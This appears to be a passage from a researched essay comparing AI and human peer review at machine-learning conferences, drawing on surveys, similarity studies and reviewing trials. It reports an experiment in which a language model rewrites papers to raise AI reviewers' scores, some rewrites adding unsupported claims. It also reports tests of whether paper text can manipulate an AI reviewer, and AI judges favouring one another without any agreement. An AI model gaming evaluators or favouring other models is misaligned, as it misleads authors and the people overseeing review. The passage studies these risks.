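The first two answers suggest that AI and human reviewers miss different things, which makes a second reviewer useful. But these are opinions from at most 1,434 responses at a conference with 28,000 committee members, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. The low figure in the last row could mean that the AI's concerns were minor, or that reviewers had already noticed them or were reluctant to change their minds. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

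Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI's largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. AI reviews did worse on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, respondents most often complained about poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance.

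The mix of respondents probably favored the AI. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they may resent a reviewer whose score got their paper rejected, whereas the AI gave no scores. The AI's advantage was smaller among committee members than among authors.

In a separate test that did not depend on opinions, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of published papers, then checked whether the reviews mentioned them. The full system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a model that wrote a review from a single prompt. The full system found 76.4% of the errors in correctness but only 44.8% of those in significance. Because AI models planted the errors and decided whether each review had caught them, the test may leave out flaws that language models tend not to notice.

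### AI and human reviews of ICLR papers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that AI should not yet write reviews, partly because AI reviewers resemble each other too much. They had AI reviewers assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and measured how similar the lists were. Identical reviews score 1.

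| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude |

AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human ones, but AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, so some of the similarity comes from style. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. The difference in similarity between AI and human reviews grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, but those sections also contain stock questions like this one. Text similarity alone therefore can't show that two reviewers found the same flaws. The Nature-family study is better evidence that AI reviewers find the same flaws, because it matched individual criticisms and found more repetition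 among AI reviewers.

Two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49, but AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15. If both groups were measuring the same quality with independent noise, and human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.34, as the 61% estimate implies, AI and human scores should correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.34) = 0.41. This calculation is rough because the 0.34 comes from a different set of conferences, but the shortfall is large. AI reviewers seem to agree partly about something that human reviewers don't reward. They also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people.

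Baumann and colleagues also examined the 75,800 reviews that ICLR received. A detection program had classified 21% of them as entirely AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, the researchers tested how well the scores separated accepted from rejected papers. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82% of the time, counting ties as half. For scores from the AI-generated reviews, the figure is 71%.

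This does not prove that the human scores were more accurate. Area chairs read the scores before deciding, so the scores influence the outcome they predict, and the chairs may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. Papers had about four reviews each, mostly from people, so the human averages usually combine more scores.

In another experiment, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the 60 papers with their AI reviews and had it rewrite each paper without running new experiments. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. The rewrites added hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust", and occasionally added new interpretations that the results did not support.

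Clearer writing can deserve a higher score, but unsupported interpretations should lower it. This test used only AI reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have resisted the same changes. Baumann and colleagues argue more broadly that a trick that fools one human reviewer may not work on the next, whereas one rewrite raised scores from two companies' models.

### Choosing reviewers and keeping them independent

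Conferences choose reviewers for each paper by letting them bid for papers and using software to match them by interest and expertise. By contrast, systems such as EigenBench have the same models judge everything. A specialist may know that an odd-looking result is normal in the field, but AI reviewers in the Nature-family study often missed such norms.

Human expertise is becoming harder to find. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid. AAAI had more test results for its AI reviewer than a conference usually has for a new human one. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the developers tried the system on papers with deliberate mathematical and logical errors, ran it repeatedly on the same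 input to check consistency, and tested whether text in a paper could manipulate it.

Parallel review keeps AI judges from seeing each other's verdicts, and conferences take similar precautions. In its call for papers for the 2027 conference, AAAI says reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own. Reviewers then discuss the paper, which can correct a misreading but also lets a confident colleague sway the others.

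Human reviewers become less independent if they consult the same few AI models. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 17,000 reviewers. The conference had two policies, one banning language models and one allowing limited use, and assigned some reviewers and papers to them at random. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it did not allow. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measures the effect of the policies better than the effect of AI help itself.

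### Weights, replies and the final decision

AI panels usually combine verdicts with a formula, whereas at a conference the area chair reads the reviews and decides how much each one should count. NeurIPS allows area chairs to depart from the reviewers' recommendations if they justify it. This discretion matters most when one reviewer is right and the others are wrong. A reviewer who finds a fatal error in a proof can point to the line, and the chair can check it and reject a paper that everyone else praised. PeerBench and Dawid-Skene would probably both rate that reviewer as less reliable.

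A chair's judgment is also harder to inspect than a formula, and chairs have their own biases. The 23% disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021 was between the committees' final recommendations, so letting senior people weigh the reviews did not remove the arbitrariness.

Authors can also reply to reviewers. If a reviewer complains that an experiment is missing, the authors can say which page it is on. In the AI panels in earlier sections, the model whose work is under review cannot reply. Authors have an interest in disputing valid criticism, but a reply that cites a specific page is easy to check. At AAAI-27, however, authors can respond only if their paper survives the first phase, so they cannot correct a misreading that gets the paper rejected early.

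### Accountability and collusion

Human reviewers can face penalties for breaking the rules. ICML detected 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to, and it rejected 497 papers tied to them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that the organisers also deleted all reviews by 51 people who had used a model for more than half of theirs. The 506 were about 3% of all reviewers, and the survey suggests that the check missed most violations, even allowing for reviewers the ban did not cover.

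The organisers stress that they penalised reviewers for breaking an agreement and were not judging the quality of the reviews. A reviewer who follows the rules but is wrong usually faces no penalty. AI judges have nothing comparable to lose, but researchers can measure their errors on labelled items and remove the worst judges, as PRE does with its exam. Few human reviewers assess enough papers for anyone to measure their accuracy this way, even if there were an answer key.

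Human reviewers also collude. In an August letter, AAAI (2026) described evidence that authors had coordinated their bids to review each other's papers. For its 2027 conference, its matching software will not assign two authors to each other's papers if both bid for them. The software will also penalise reciprocal assignments that arise without bids, and the committee will check any that remain for suspicious scores. NeurIPS threatens colluders with removal from the reviewing system, rejection of all their papers and a report to their employers.

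In AI peer review, models normally judge each other, as in EigenBench and PiCO. An ordinary model gains nothing from a high score, so it has no reason to agree to trade high scores with another model. But models can favour each other without an agreement, as EigenBench's secret-word experiment showed. Preventing two models from judging each other would not stop this, because a third model with the same preference would still give both higher scores.

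### Training and fashion among human reviewers

Baumann and colleagues argue that combining reviews at a conference partly cancels out human errors, but not AI errors, because human reviewers have different expertise and biases. The difference is one of degree, since Kohli's human panels had about twice as many effective votes as the AI panel, and even that estimate leaves out any habits that real reviewers share.

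Researchers in the same field learn from the same textbooks, read the same journals and compete for the same grants, so they can share blind spots. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from their own papers, and 5,259 gave usable ratings. The scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that seemed likely to be true than ideas that seemed novel, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. Scientists also tend not to publish experiments that find no effect. Reviewers from the same field could all reject an unusual idea for the same bad reason.

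The survey asked scientists what they would choose to work on, not whether a paper deserved publication. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses were AI-generated, and the most cited scientists were less willing to pursue them even when they rated them just as highly.

AI judges can inherit these preferences and add others. Bao and colleagues found that two AI judges rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-generated hypotheses 7.30 and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The judges also scored most hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Bao and colleagues warn that when an AI evaluator shares its training data with the model it assesses, their agreement may come from "shared priors instead of shared standards".

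Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. In biology and social science, it correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher between 62% and 69% of the time. They point out that this is higher than the 61% agreement between human reviewers, but the reviewers were judging full papers, not hypotheses. A model that learns scientists' preferences this well will also learn their preference for familiar ideas, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs encodes current taste.

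### Limiting what one review can decide

In an October 2026 essay, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues argue that better reviewers, human or AI, cannot solve the problem alone. They sorted ten criteria from conference and journal guidelines by whether anyone can establish the right answer at the time of review. They considered only one, the completeness of reporting, relatively easy to verify. For five others, including technical correctness, reviewers can check part of the evidence. For the other four (novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue), reviewers have no reliable ground truth when they must decide.

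Without ground truth, it is hard to tell which reviewers are good or to train an AI on correct examples. Past reviews contain the same inconsistent judgments that the AI is supposed to improve on. Wang and colleagues therefore propose to limit how much influence a judgment can have before someone has checked it. Their proposal has four principles:

- The person or model that writes a criticism should not also turn it into a score or recommendation.
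- A second evaluator should check whether an important judgment has evidence behind it, reads the paper correctly and matters enough to affect the decision.
- Authors and others should be able to challenge a judgment and get it changed or withdrawn.
- If a judgment affected a decision and later proves poorly supported, the record should show this.

In one version, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people check it before forming their own judgments. Separately, people write critiques, and an AI assigns the score that best fits each critique and looks for poorly supported claims. An area chair sees both sets of results and decides. In this form of direct review, people and AI models check each other. If they make different kinds of mistakes, as the AAAI survey suggests, this should catch more errors than having one AI check another.

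Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on a single borderline paper. Four people checked an AI critique, and an area chair made the decision. All four found checking the critique easier than writing an ordinary review, but only two chose to consult the paper. Without reading the paper, a checker can judge whether a criticism sounds reasonable but cannot tell whether it is true. The AI identified some human reviews whose scores did not match their reasoning. The chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder than usual. The test shows that people can follow the procedure, but one paper is too few to show whether it improves decisions.

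A second check cannot supply missing ground truth, and agreement does not prove a review correct, as the essay states. But the essay understates the benefit of adding reviewers. If disagreement is mostly independent noise, going from three to six reviewers would make decisions noticeably steadier. The obstacle is finding enough qualified people, and the proposal similarly needs somebody to carry out the extra checks.

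### Cost, speed and coverage

AI review has strong practical advantages. The computing for reviews of all of AAAI's papers cost less than $1 per paper and under $23,000 in total, and every paper received the same checks within a day. Human reviews vary more, and in the AAAI survey, authors' ratings of their thoroughness were more spread out than the ratings for AI reviews. An AI reviewer can also run calculations and search for related work on every paper, steps that overworked volunteers may skip.

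A second AI review would cost as little as the first but would probably add much less, so ten AI reviews are a poor substitute for reviews by ten different experts.

The evidence on the quality of AI reviews is mixed, but quality is no longer an obvious objection to using them. In King and Worthington's own experiment, AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts. They also cite two comparisons from 2026. In the first, on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the second, on 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven measures.

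AI reviews are easiest to justify when mistakes do little harm. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML let authors submit drafts to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, each within about 30 minutes. Only the authors could see the feedback. Authors know their own work and can ignore false criticism. An AI review that helps decide whether a paper is accepted needs stronger evidence, because the authors may not get a chance to correct it.

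Two conferences designed trials in 2026 to provide some of that evidence. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with an AI model and little guidance, or with an AI model and structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows authors an AI review after they have replied to the human reviews and asks them how accurate it is. The NeurIPS trial has the comparison group that AAAI's pilot lacked, but both trials judge quality by people's opinions of a review, so neither would reveal a flaw that the AI, the area chair and the authors all missed.
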